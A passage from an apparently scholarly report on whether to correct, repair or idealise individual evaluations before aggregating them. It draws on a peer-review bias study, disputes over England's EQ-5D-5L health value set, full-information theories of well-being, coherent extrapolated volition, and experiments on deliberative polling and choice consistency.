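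A recent method for academic peer review has a milder form of the problem with minorities. Reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and give it an overall rating. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) estimate how the reviewers as a whole turn the separate scores into a rating, assuming only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the rating. They call a review's departure from that pattern "commensuration bias", and estimate, under a simplified model of the process, that removing it would change nearly 16% of the decisions at the 2026 conference. A reviewer who cares unusually much about soundness will show up as biased, though she may only hold a minority view of what makes a good paper. Correcting for this is reasonable in peer review, because an author's prospects shouldn't depend on which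 reviewer she draws, and Kitch and Shah suggest that someone look at a flagged review before altering it. An organiser who aggregates evaluations of world states has less reason to make such a correction, because he set out to combine people's differing priorities.

### Should more competent people count for more?

Even if the weights were accurate, it might be wrong to use them. John Stuart Mill defended something similar in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), arguing that most adults should have a vote and that some should have several. He rejected wealth as a qualification for extra votes and wanted a sign of mental ability, such as a skilled occupation or a university degree. A poor man could also qualify by examination. But Mill thought the educated should never have enough votes to legislate for their own class against everyone else. In this report's terms, he treated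 a vote as both claim and evidence. He thought everyone had enough at stake to deserve a voice, but that people with greater mental ability should have a larger one.

The philosopher Jason Brennan gives a more recent defence in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares voters to jurors. A defendant has a right not to be sent to prison by jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks people have a similar right not to live under laws that an incompetent electorate imposed. He denies that voting is a personal liberty like choosing one's religion, because voters exercise power over others.

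One of the schemes he discusses is closer to repair than to plural voting. Everyone votes, takes a short test of political knowledge and gives details such as their age, sex and income. Statisticians then estimate how a public with the same make-up would have voted if everybody had passed the test. This gives the poor, for instance, weight in proportion to their share of the population. But it replaces an uninformed poor woman's vote with an estimate based on informed people with similar recorded traits, who may differ from her in other ways.

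David Estlund grants in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know better than others how to govern, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. He holds that political authority needs a justification acceptable from all reasonable points of view, and that people can reasonably reject almost any list of the wise. He adds that the educated may share harmful biases that nobody has yet identified. Statisticians could correct for known biases, such as those that go with class or race, but not for these. Brennan replies that badly informed voters don't know which policies would serve their interests, so their votes already protect them poorly. That may be true of complicated economic policy, but it is less convincing when people are judging how good a state of the world would be for them, because they have knowledge about this that an expert lacks.

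Estlund's objections are much weaker against a discount for fever. The discount doesn't rank anyone as a worse judge in general, and Dita would probably accept it once she recovered. Repair also respects her claim, but it gives the organisers more power. Excluding her cuts Y's lead by 10 points, while repairing her scores cuts it by 14, because the organisers are in effect filling in her ballot. They should let her confirm the repaired scores whenever she can.

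### Inconsistent answers in a health survey

Health economists have had to make these choices when patients' treatment depended on them. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. To compare treatments, NICE combines length of life with a value for each state of health. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire describes health by five levels of difficulty on each of five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. This gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ states. A "value set" assigns each state a number on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

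Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Valuing Health-Related Quality of Life*, built one for England from interviews with 996 members of the public. Each person valued ten states by "time trade-off", saying how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in the state. An answer of five years gives the state a value of 0.5. A longer version of the task allowed values down to −1 for states that seemed worse than death. Each person also chose between the states in seven pairs, and a statistical model combined the two kinds of answer to estimate values for the states that nobody had valued.

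Devlin and colleagues excluded 84 people whose answers made little sense, which left 912. Of those excluded, 23 had given all ten states the same value, and 61 had rated the worst possible state no lower than the mildest one they saw. The researchers wanted to remove answers that could not be true preferences without discarding others merely because they were inconvenient. They also reinterpreted some answers, which is similar to repairing them. Another 150 people had given several states a value of exactly 0. The researchers took this as reluctance to go lower, so the model treated those zeros as "0 or less". They handled some inconsistent answers from 27 more people in the same way.

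According to the study's table of participants, the exclusions removed a larger share of people from ethnic minorities (15 of 82, or 18%) than of White people (68 of 900, or 8%). They also removed 12 of the 65 people whose main language was not English. These numbers are small, and language may account for much of the difference. If so, the researchers might have repaired some of these evaluations by interviewing people in their own language instead of excluding them.

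The health department then commissioned an independent review of the data and the model. Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020), in *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, report that 47% of the people left after the exclusions had valued more than a fifth of their states inconsistently, for example by giving a worse state a value no lower than a better one. The figure was 24% in the survey behind the older, three-level version of the questionnaire. The reviewers found that 94% of the original participants showed at least one anomaly on their broadest list, and the exclusions hardly reduced this share. People who said the task was difficult were less likely to give anomalous answers. The reviewers suspect that these people were trying harder, so giving less weight to evaluators who report difficulty might well discount the most careful ones. They also found serious faults in the statistical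 model and recommended collecting new data.

Several researchers from the original study replied in *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England* (van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues, 2020) that many of the supposed anomalies could be real preferences. Someone may think a slight problem with walking is bad, but not bad enough to give up any of his life to avoid it, and so give it the same value as full health. Someone who thinks two terrible states are both as bad as the scale allows has to give both −1. When the researchers counted everyone interviewed for each survey, 56.7% of people in the new survey had at least one inconsistency, against 75.2% in the older one. They say the reviewers had compared the new data with old data that already excluded the worst answers.

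They also showed that the inconsistent answers fell almost symmetrically above and below the model's predictions, which suggests that the errors largely cancel out in the average. That is a good reply if the errors are noise, but it can't rule out a bias that affects consistent and inconsistent people alike, because the predictions come from the same survey. Devlin and colleagues had noticed that the share of states people rated worse than death varied with the interviewer, and such errors are not independent. Denzil Fiebig, an economist who assessed the dispute, thought some of the criticisms applied to such studies in general. In *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L* (2019), he expected that settling the dispute would take "some sensible middle ground".

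NICE decided not to use the England value set, citing the reviewers' findings and four independent experts' reports. In its *Position statement*, it told companies to convert answers from the new questionnaire into the old one and keep using the older values, although these had also been criticised.

*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports values from a new survey of 1,200 interviews across all four nations of the United Kingdom, in which people valued 102 states by time trade-off. The researchers had the quality of the data independently assessed throughout the interviews. Unlike exclusions afterwards, checks during a survey let researchers retrain an interviewer before the next interview if respondents seem confused. The new set puts the worst state at −0.567 (*EQ-5D population norms for England*), close to the −0.594 of the old three-level set and far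 below the −0.285 of the England set. The treatment of inconsistent answers and zeros may explain part of the gap between the new set and the England set, but the surveys also differed in their populations, tasks and statistical models, so the comparison doesn't show how much.

NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the UK EQ-5D-5L value set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), published by the drug industry's trade association. The economists' institute OHE explains in *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* that the new values are higher on average and span a narrower range, especially for mild and moderate problems. An extra year of life in moderate health therefore counts for more than before, and an improvement from moderate to good health counts for less. This tends to make cancer drugs that extend life look better value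 for money, and treatments that only relieve symptoms look worse.

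## What a person would say after reflection

The health researchers dropped or reinterpreted an answer only when something about it looked wrong. But someone whose answers were consistent might still have answered differently if she had known more about the illness or had a month to think. Many philosophers and economists define a person's good, or her real preferences, by an idealised evaluation, the one she would give under better conditions, though they disagree about what those conditions are.

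### Four recipes

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that if people fully acquainted with two options prefer one of them, moral considerations aside, that one is better for them. Modern "full-information" theories turn this into an account of well-being, on which a thing is good for you if you would want it once you knew all about your options. Everyday cases make this attractive. In an example used in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995), someone wants to drink from a glass without knowing it is poisoned.

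Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times, and the desires that survive count as rational. Someone who gives low scores to every state with dogs in it, because a dog bit him when he was four, might lose the aversion this way. Brandt wanted only facts and logic to change the person, with no praise, blame or pressure from a therapist. But vividness can also remove attitudes we admire. An honest official who refuses bribes might start taking them if he pictured often enough what a bribe would buy.

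Peter Railton's 1986 version separates the informed person from the person whose good is in question. A fully informed and rational Eli considers the actual Eli's situation and says what he would want the actual Eli to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, calls this the advice model. Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller who craves milk but doesn't know he is dehydrated. Milk would make him worse, so his informed self would want him to want clear fluids. The separation matters because informed people have different needs. A fully informed Eli would have no use for a doctor or a map, but he would want the actual Eli to have both.

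The economist John Harsanyi wanted preferences he could add up across people. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he defines a person's "true" preferences as those the person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. He then excludes antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism, envy or malice. He does this for a moral reason and does not claim that better information would rid people of malice. He argues that utilitarians care about people out of goodwill, which does not require helping one person hurt another.

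Suppose Ana gave Y only 2 because she resents Eli, who would do well there, and she would have given it 5 without the resentment. Harsanyi would use the 5. He later proposed leaving out all preferences about how other people's lives go, including kind ones. This would also prevent the double counting of Ana's pleasure in Ben's welfare.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so he would ask for B if he knew more. If he thought faster, he would find now a better plan that would otherwise have taken him another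 week of thought.

The condition about the people we wish we were goes further. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but in fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his plan, so Yudkowsky would not count it as part of what Fred wants. The last condition is included because people change one another's minds, so a person extrapolated alone might turn out very differently. It also means that people's views are partly combined during the extrapolation, before any averaging.

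Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become doubtful, and admits that they are makeshift:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. At a short distance Fred would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he would reject a banana on getting one and complain on not getting one.
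- Spread is unpredictability, as when the most anyone can say is that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.

The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, with little muddle or spread, and few people strongly object. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If there is too much muddle and spread, the AI should consult a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

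Yudkowsky has no rule like Harsanyi's against malice. Fred's plan drops out because Fred himself rejects hatred as a motive, so a man who was proud of his hatred might keep it. A few such people could do great damage under some methods of settling disagreements. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, credits Thomas Cederborg with an example. Suppose people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a lottery gives one random person complete control. One person in a hundred really wants to create a hell for everybody else, a hundred times as bad as the good future would be good. If the good future is worth 1 and an empty one 0, the lottery is worth

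$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

to each of the others. They would do better to let the malicious 1% have every resource, in return for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky accepts that this is reason enough not to start the bargaining from such a lottery.

### Correcting Chen's belief

Chen's case requires only the simplest part of these recipes, correcting one false belief. This is a short-distance extrapolation, because Chen would presumably accept the new scores of 6, 7 and 5 once someone explained the mistake.

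| Corrections made | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Chen's belief | 5.4 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Dita's fever | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Both | 6.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

Correcting Chen's scores alone leaves Y in front. Once the organisers have corrected Dita's scores, correcting Chen's as well doesn't change the order, but it raises X's lead over Z from 0.2 to 1.0. A lead of 0.2 would disappear if one evaluator gave Z one more point, so the second correction makes the result much more secure.

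The organisers can also check their work by telling Chen the truth and asking again. They can't do that when the method requires all the relevant facts, and most objections to idealised evaluations start from this limitation.

### Lives that no one can compare from inside

A fully informed adviser would have to know what each possible life is like for the person who lives it. David Sobel, who later defended idealisation, attacked this requirement in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) and concluded that the full-information approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of his argument by the essayist Gwern, distinguishes two ways an adviser might get this knowledge.

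If the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, he will miss part of what some of them are like. Part of growing up in an isolated religious village, for example, is never having known anything else, and someone who remembers fifty other lives can't experience that. If he instead forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end, the judgements he made within different lives may conflict, and he needs some way of deciding which to trust. He could use the tastes he happens to have at the end, but that requires a reason why those tastes should decide.

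Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a related problem about choosing between very different lives, such as a religious and a secular one. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, contrasts this with choosing an ice cream flavour. Trying liquorice instead of peach doesn't change your tastes, but a person who chooses between a life of sympathy and one of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to lose. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change character so completely that they would have no settled personality from which to prefer either.

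Norlin thinks this shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also points out that the argument applies to full-information theories and not to more modest ones, such as one that asks what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, likewise allows that a more modest condition might avoid both Sobel's and Rosati's objections. Murphy quotes Sobel's suggestion that the limitations removed by full information are fundamental in shaping our capacity to value anything. If that is right, someone without those limitations might be worse placed to judge our lives.

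Other defenders, whose replies Gwern collects, accept a rough ranking. Stephen Campbell would have the adviser compare lives two at a time and accept an order that is accurate but not precise. Anton Tupa argues that the adviser need not take up the viewpoint of each life, since knowing enough facts about it may be enough. One of Gwern's readers added that he could tell a day spent with a good book from a day spent being beaten up by baboons. That comparison is easy, but the theory also has to cover hard ones, and a rough ranking leaves some pairs of lives unranked.

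This is harder for world states, because to judge how good Y would be overall, Eli would have to appreciate the lives of everyone in it, including people whose lives are quite unlike his own or one another's.

Rosati also doubts that the adviser's wishes have any authority over the actual person. Suppose a man freely tells his friends their faults and lacks the empathy to grasp how this hurts them. His adviser must have that empathy to understand the harm. The man may then care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares about what he would order if he loved it. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's motivations include ideals about what sort of person to be. If the tactless man would like to be kinder, he has a reason to listen to a kinder adviser. If he has no such wish, Beaulieu's reply doesn't give him a reason to listen.

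### The order in which arguments arrive

Even an evaluator who eventually hears every argument may end up with different views depending on which came first. Suppose that each argument moves Chen's score halfway from where it stands, $s$, towards some target $t$:

$$s' = \frac{s + t}{2}$$

Chen's corrected score for Y is 7. An argument about freedom moves the score halfway to 10, and an argument about inequality moves it halfway to 2. If Chen hears about freedom first, the score goes to 8.5 and then to 5.25. In the other order, it goes to 4.5 and then to 7.25. Chen gives X a 6, so the order determines whether X or Y scores higher. Repeating the arguments, as in Brandt's recipe, doesn't solve the problem. If Chen keeps hearing the two in turn, the score ends up alternating between about 7.3 after the freedom argument and 4.7 after the inequality argument.

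The order of the arguments would make no difference if each one added or subtracted a fixed number of points. Nor would it matter to an ideal statistician who treated arguments as evidence and multiplied the odds by the strength of each. A defender could therefore require that ideal reflection not depend on order, and count any dependence as a mistake in reasoning. This would be reasonable if there were a fact about how good Y is. But nobody has shown that, without such a fact, people reason badly when they change gradually and their earlier changes affect what they find convincing later.

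*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a harder case, in which a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may think it brainwashes people, but once she has read it, she will think it showed her something true. We already know what she would think after reading the novel, and that doesn't settle whether her reflection should include it.

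Nobody knows whether people who reflect for long enough would converge regardless of the order in which they consider things. In Chen's case, the order doesn't affect the overall result. Y's mean is 4.65 if Chen rates it 5.25 and 5.05 if Chen rates it 7.25, both below X's mean of 6.6.

### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why subjectivists, who think that a person's desires make things good for that person, would improve those desires first. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time and a weak battery may make the watch wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to check the battery. Enoch concludes that subjectivists likewise have no good reason to improve the desires, unless they secretly believe in a right answer that the desires might miss.

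Someone who takes evaluations as evidence can easily answer Enoch's argument, because on that view Chen is like the watch and the false belief is like the weak battery. The argument is a problem for people who take evaluations as claims. If Chen's scores count because they are Chen's, it isn't obvious why anyone should replace them with the scores of a better-informed Chen who doesn't exist.

In his later paper, Sobel answers that the desires need to be about the option as it would really be. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order, so that she responds to the ice cream and not to the lingering taste of toothpaste. The test doesn't presuppose a correct flavour, and its designers don't need to know which one will win. Similarly, someone who has never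 tasted pineapple and has no desire for it might still benefit from eating some, if he would love the taste.

Sobel's reply gives a convincing reason to correct Chen, who scored X while believing something false about it. But it supports only the parts of each recipe that help people understand the options more accurately. It doesn't support removing Fred's hatred, since Fred may understand exactly what killing Steve would involve. Harsanyi's rule against malice needs a separate moral argument, which he offers. Much of what Harsanyi and Yudkowsky wanted idealisation to achieve therefore needs support beyond Sobel's reply.

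Some philosophers admit that our ordinary idea of value assumes an independent right answer, and propose replacing it with a similar idea that doesn't. Enoch concedes that his objection is much weaker against their view.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Economists who study irrational choice take a similar approach. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler judge people's choices by what they would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. It assumes that the agent already has stable preferences, which the economist can recover just by removing the distortions. But psychologists have found no such agent, and nobody has explained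 how it would reason its way to its preferences.

In one thought experiment, Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to decide how much health matters compared with enjoyment, and he may have no way to calculate that. If he can't, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is in front, as Joe does.

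An experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss shows the same difficulty in numerical valuations. Students who had just been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it, while students who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Already owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But we can't infer from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, and we might not be able to work it out even with perfect reasoning. An organiser who asked people what they would give up to keep Y, and then what they would give up to get it, might find the same kind of gap.

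Infante and colleagues accept correction where there is an objective standard. If two electricity suppliers sell the same product and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, it is reasonable to call that a mistake. Chen's false belief is a similar mistake, because the facts don't depend on what Chen thinks. Their critique applies to corrections that go beyond the facts.

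Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. Beck argues that economists can use structural standards to make sense of purified preferences without supposing that a flawless reasoner is hidden inside the person.

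The difficulty is that inconsistent attitudes can often be made consistent in more than one way. The statistician Leonard Savage discovered this about himself. He preferred a certain 500,000 dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of 2,500,000, an 89% chance of 500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of 2,500,000 to an 11% chance of 500,000. If nothing has a utility of 0, and $u$ gives the utility of each prize in millions of dollars, these two preferences require

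$$0.11\,u(0.5) > 0.10\,u(2.5) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.10\,u(2.5) > 0.11\,u(0.5)$$

Savage's two preferences were inconsistent. After rearranging the gambles as tickets in a single lottery and thinking again, he reversed the second preference, though reversing the first would have made him just as consistent. He had a definite preference after reflection, but it would be odd to say that he had held it all along. It would be even harder to justify attributing a preference to him if the people running a survey had chosen which one to reverse.

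### Who has to obey the idealised self?

Carlsmith's best guess used to be that something like idealisation makes things valuable, but he came to doubt that it could have the authority claimed for it. A fully informed version of him would need a mind far beyond any human one, so he imagines himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, but can't explain why to the present Carlsmith, who would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass. The being says that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't see what would determine whether it has seen something precious or become an alien with a human past.

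Carlsmith considers letting the actual person choose the procedure, but people can be torn about how to reflect just as they are torn about what to value, and they can choose badly. Some would pick a procedure that protected their false beliefs for ever. Letting the idealised person choose is circular, and that person's approval is far too easy a test to pass, since a thoroughly brainwashed man may sincerely approve of his brainwashing. It is also unclear how much reflection is enough. Carlsmith wonders why ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years should settle what he should value, rather than a hundred copies, or a billion years.

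Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are advisers whom a person can follow or ignore. He thinks people have to create some of their values by choosing, and that a prediction about a hypothetical self cannot replace those choices. But he accepts that people can be mistaken about how to get what they already value, so his argument does not count against Chen's correction.

Carlsmith's conclusion is more awkward for organisers than for individuals. He can decide for himself how far to trust the being with the galaxy-sized brain, but organisers who replace Ben's scores with those of a reflective Ben make that decision for Ben. They could instead show Ben their estimate of the reflective scores, give their reasons, and let him accept or reject it. That would respect his authority over his own values, but it works only if he can understand the reasons.

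### Acting on agreement, or stopping early

Defenders don't need a single perfect way to work out what a person would say after reflection if they act only where many reasonable ways agree. Carlsmith himself thinks that hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, and that doing so would therefore be a mistake, even if those versions disagreed about much else. Arbital applies the same idea to groups. If people's extrapolated wishes are the same about not letting anyone wipe out humanity but differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the extinction and not interfere with the toppings.

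We can work out how much disagreement X's lead would survive. Suppose the organisers have corrected Chen and Dita, and that further reflection could move any person's score for any state by up to $d$ points in either direction. At worst X falls by $d$ and Z rises by $d$, so X is certain to stay ahead only if

$$6.6 - d > 5.6 + d$$

which means that $d$ must be less than 0.5. It would take an unlucky pattern for everyone to move against X at once, but experiments on deliberation suggest that people can move by more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The organisers might well find that X is best on most idealisations and Z on a few.

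When different idealisations lead to different evaluations, a rule of acting only where they agree gives no answer, but the organisers may still have to choose. If they do nothing, the world will still move towards some state, and the people who prefer that state will get their way without having to argue for it. The rule also depends on which idealisations are included, and with enough strange ones, nothing would count as agreed.

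The other defence is to stop after a modest improvement, as Norlin's and Murphy's remarks about limited information suggest. Yudkowsky recommends something like this to humans, but not to AIs. He thinks we are bad at working out what other people would want after reflection and too fond of interfering in their lives for their own good, so a friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily accept. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. This rule would allow us to correct Chen's belief, and Dita's scores if she confirmed the correction when well, but would leave Ana's, Ben's and Eli's evaluations unchanged.

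A short-distance extrapolation cannot correct mistakes that a person would defend. In an example from Arbital, the ancient Greeks instruct a superintelligent AI to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Many of them would have heard the case against war and still disagreed, so a short-distance extrapolation would have left the instruction in place. A longer one might have overturned it, but the actual Greeks could not then have told whether the AI had understood them better than they understood themselves or had replaced their values with its designers'.

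## How far deliberation changes stated views

Researchers can't observe what the five evaluators would say after unlimited reflection, but they can give people a few days to think about a question and compare their answers before and after. To interpret the difference, they need to know how much people's answers change when they are asked twice without deliberating in between.

### How often people contradict themselves

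Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed online participants pairs of fictional kidney patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in, for example, how many years the transplant would add to their lives, how many elderly dependents they had and how long they had waited. Participants answered 60 questions a session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the order shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 52 people in the larger study and 19 in the smaller one.

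On the three easy questions, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On the three controversial ones they gave it 86% to 88% of the time, and only 5 of the 52 never contradicted themselves on any repeated question. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give two different answers to the same question with probability

$$2 \times 0.86 \times 0.14 \approx 0.24$$

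A survey before and after a debate would therefore record a change of mind in about a quarter of such people even if the debate had no effect on them.

People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause of the changes. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature of the patients. People were less consistent when those weights made the two patients nearly equal, so much of the instability probably comes from close choices. If the errors were independent, asking the same question three times and taking the majority would recover the usual answer about 95% of the time, up from 86%. But if someone is evenly torn, the majority answer will be random.

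The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and used the models to predict millions of other choices. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of these choices, and models of different people agreed on about 73%. Part of the disagreement comes from imprecision in the models, since models of an artificial chooser who followed fixed rules agreed on only 89%. Even so, an organiser who modelled Ben's values from one afternoon's answers could get a noticeably different model from his answers the following week.

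### America in One Room

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think if people had time and good information. The organisers survey a random sample, then bring them together for a weekend. Participants read briefing materials that advisers with opposing views have checked for balance, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the original questions again in private. A control group answers the same questions without taking part.

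*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, the best-known American deliberation experiment. In September 2019, 523 registered voters completed a weekend of deliberation in Dallas, and 844 others served as the control group. Both groups rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, Democrats and Republicans began far apart, with many Democrats at one end of the scale and many Republicans at the other.

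Some of the changes were large. Republicans' average support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72, while Democrats' fell from 3.30 to 2.39. Republicans also moved from opposing to supporting protection from deportation for people brought to the country illegally as children (4.64 to 6.11). But Republicans disliked the Green New Deal slightly more after discussing it, and the gap between the parties on that proposal didn't shrink. The control group hardly changed, so people's tendency to answer the same question differently at different times can't explain the large shifts.

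Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed the same people for a year. They combined the 26 polarised proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' averages were:

| Issue area | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
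| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

The direction of the change depended on the subject, with views on immigration and the economy moving in opposite directions. In our example, X's lead after the repairs is safe only if scores move by less than half a point. The average participant moved further than that in a weekend in three of the five areas here, although rating policies is not the same task as rating whole world states.

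Most of the change had disappeared after ten months. Only the small shift on health care lasted, and when Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants' overall scores with the control group's, they found no apparent long-term effect of the weekend. Yet in voting intentions for 2020, Biden led Trump by 28.2 points among the participants and by only 3.8 in the control group. The participants had been somewhat more liberal from the start, which explains some of the gap, but a model that took starting views into account still underestimated support for Biden among participants with moderately liberal scores. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged with politics. Participants were more likely than the control group to be following the campaign closely and to think their own opinions worth hearing.

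Information alone changes views much less. Fishkin and colleagues say that when the parts of deliberative polls have been tested separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. An organiser who wants to predict what Eli would say "with more information" therefore has to decide whether that includes talking to people who disagree with him, because this may change the prediction.

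### What groups do to their members

Discussion can also change people's answers for bad reasons. Cass Sunstein argues that groups tend to move towards a more extreme version of the view they started with, because most of the arguments their members hear favour that view and because people want to fit in. Deliberative polls try to prevent both problems by presenting each side's case in the briefing materials, taking no group vote, and letting participants keep their final opinions private from each other.

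Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, checked whether this works, using 21 deliberative polls and 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. If a group's mean moves from $\bar{A}_1$ to $\bar{A}_2$ and its standard deviation from $s_1$ to $s_2$, then

$$H = s_1 - s_2, \qquad P = S(\bar{A}_2 - \bar{A}_1), \qquad D = R(\bar{A}_2 - \bar{A}_1)$$

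$H$ is positive if the members' views have become more alike. $S$ is 1 if the group began above the midpoint and −1 if it began below, so $P$ is positive if the group has moved towards the nearer extreme. $R$ is 1 if the socially advantaged members (men, or people with more education or income) began above the group's mean and −1 if they began below, so $D$ is positive if the group has moved in their direction.

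Suppose our five evaluators discuss X, and their repaired scores of 10, 10, 6, 6 and 1 become 9, 9, 8, 8 and 6. The mean rises from 6.6 to 8.0 and the spread falls by two-thirds, so the group's views have become more alike and more extreme. Eli might have given in to the others or heard a good argument for X, and we can't tell which from one group's scores. Across thousands of cases, though, social pressure should push all three measures above zero on average, and there is no obvious reason why good arguments would. Luskin and colleagues found no strong or regular tendency towards any of the three.

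This is reassuring about well-run discussions, but it doesn't show that people ended up nearer to what they would think after unlimited reflection, which nobody has measured. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) provides more direct evidence on that point, linking changes of opinion after deliberation to people's selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments. However, different ways of judging an argument's quality gave different associations with the outcome, so someone has to decide what counts as a good argument before using the result.

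### Choosing between a principle and a choice

Leonard Savage changed one of his inconsistent preferences after reconsidering it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people would do the same. They explained six standard rules of consistent choice to 110 people, using coloured circles instead of mathematics. One was transitivity, which says that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Participants could adopt a rule, which might then determine their choice between lotteries for real money.

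About 85% of participants adopted any given rule. To check that they weren't just being agreeable, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the same situation, and only about 10% wanted those. The participants then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

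Finally, the researchers showed people where their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted. People could change the choices, give up the rule, do some of both, or change nothing. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the contradiction in place in just over a third.

Most people who resolved a conflict therefore changed their choices to fit the rule, as Savage did, which is good evidence that some inconsistent choices are mistakes by the person's own standards. But an organiser who changed every such choice to fit the rule would have matched the person's own decision less than half the time, even though each person had endorsed the rule minutes earlier. Correcting a person's evaluations of world states to fit their stated principles would probably be harder, since those principles are much vaguer than transitivity.

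It is also unclear how much people reflected before revising their choices. In a shorter online version, people who did worse on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to change their choices to fit the rule, and those who did so decided very quickly. They might have seen the mistake at once or given in to a rule that sounded authoritative. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that both main ways of running such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching".

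### An AI mediator

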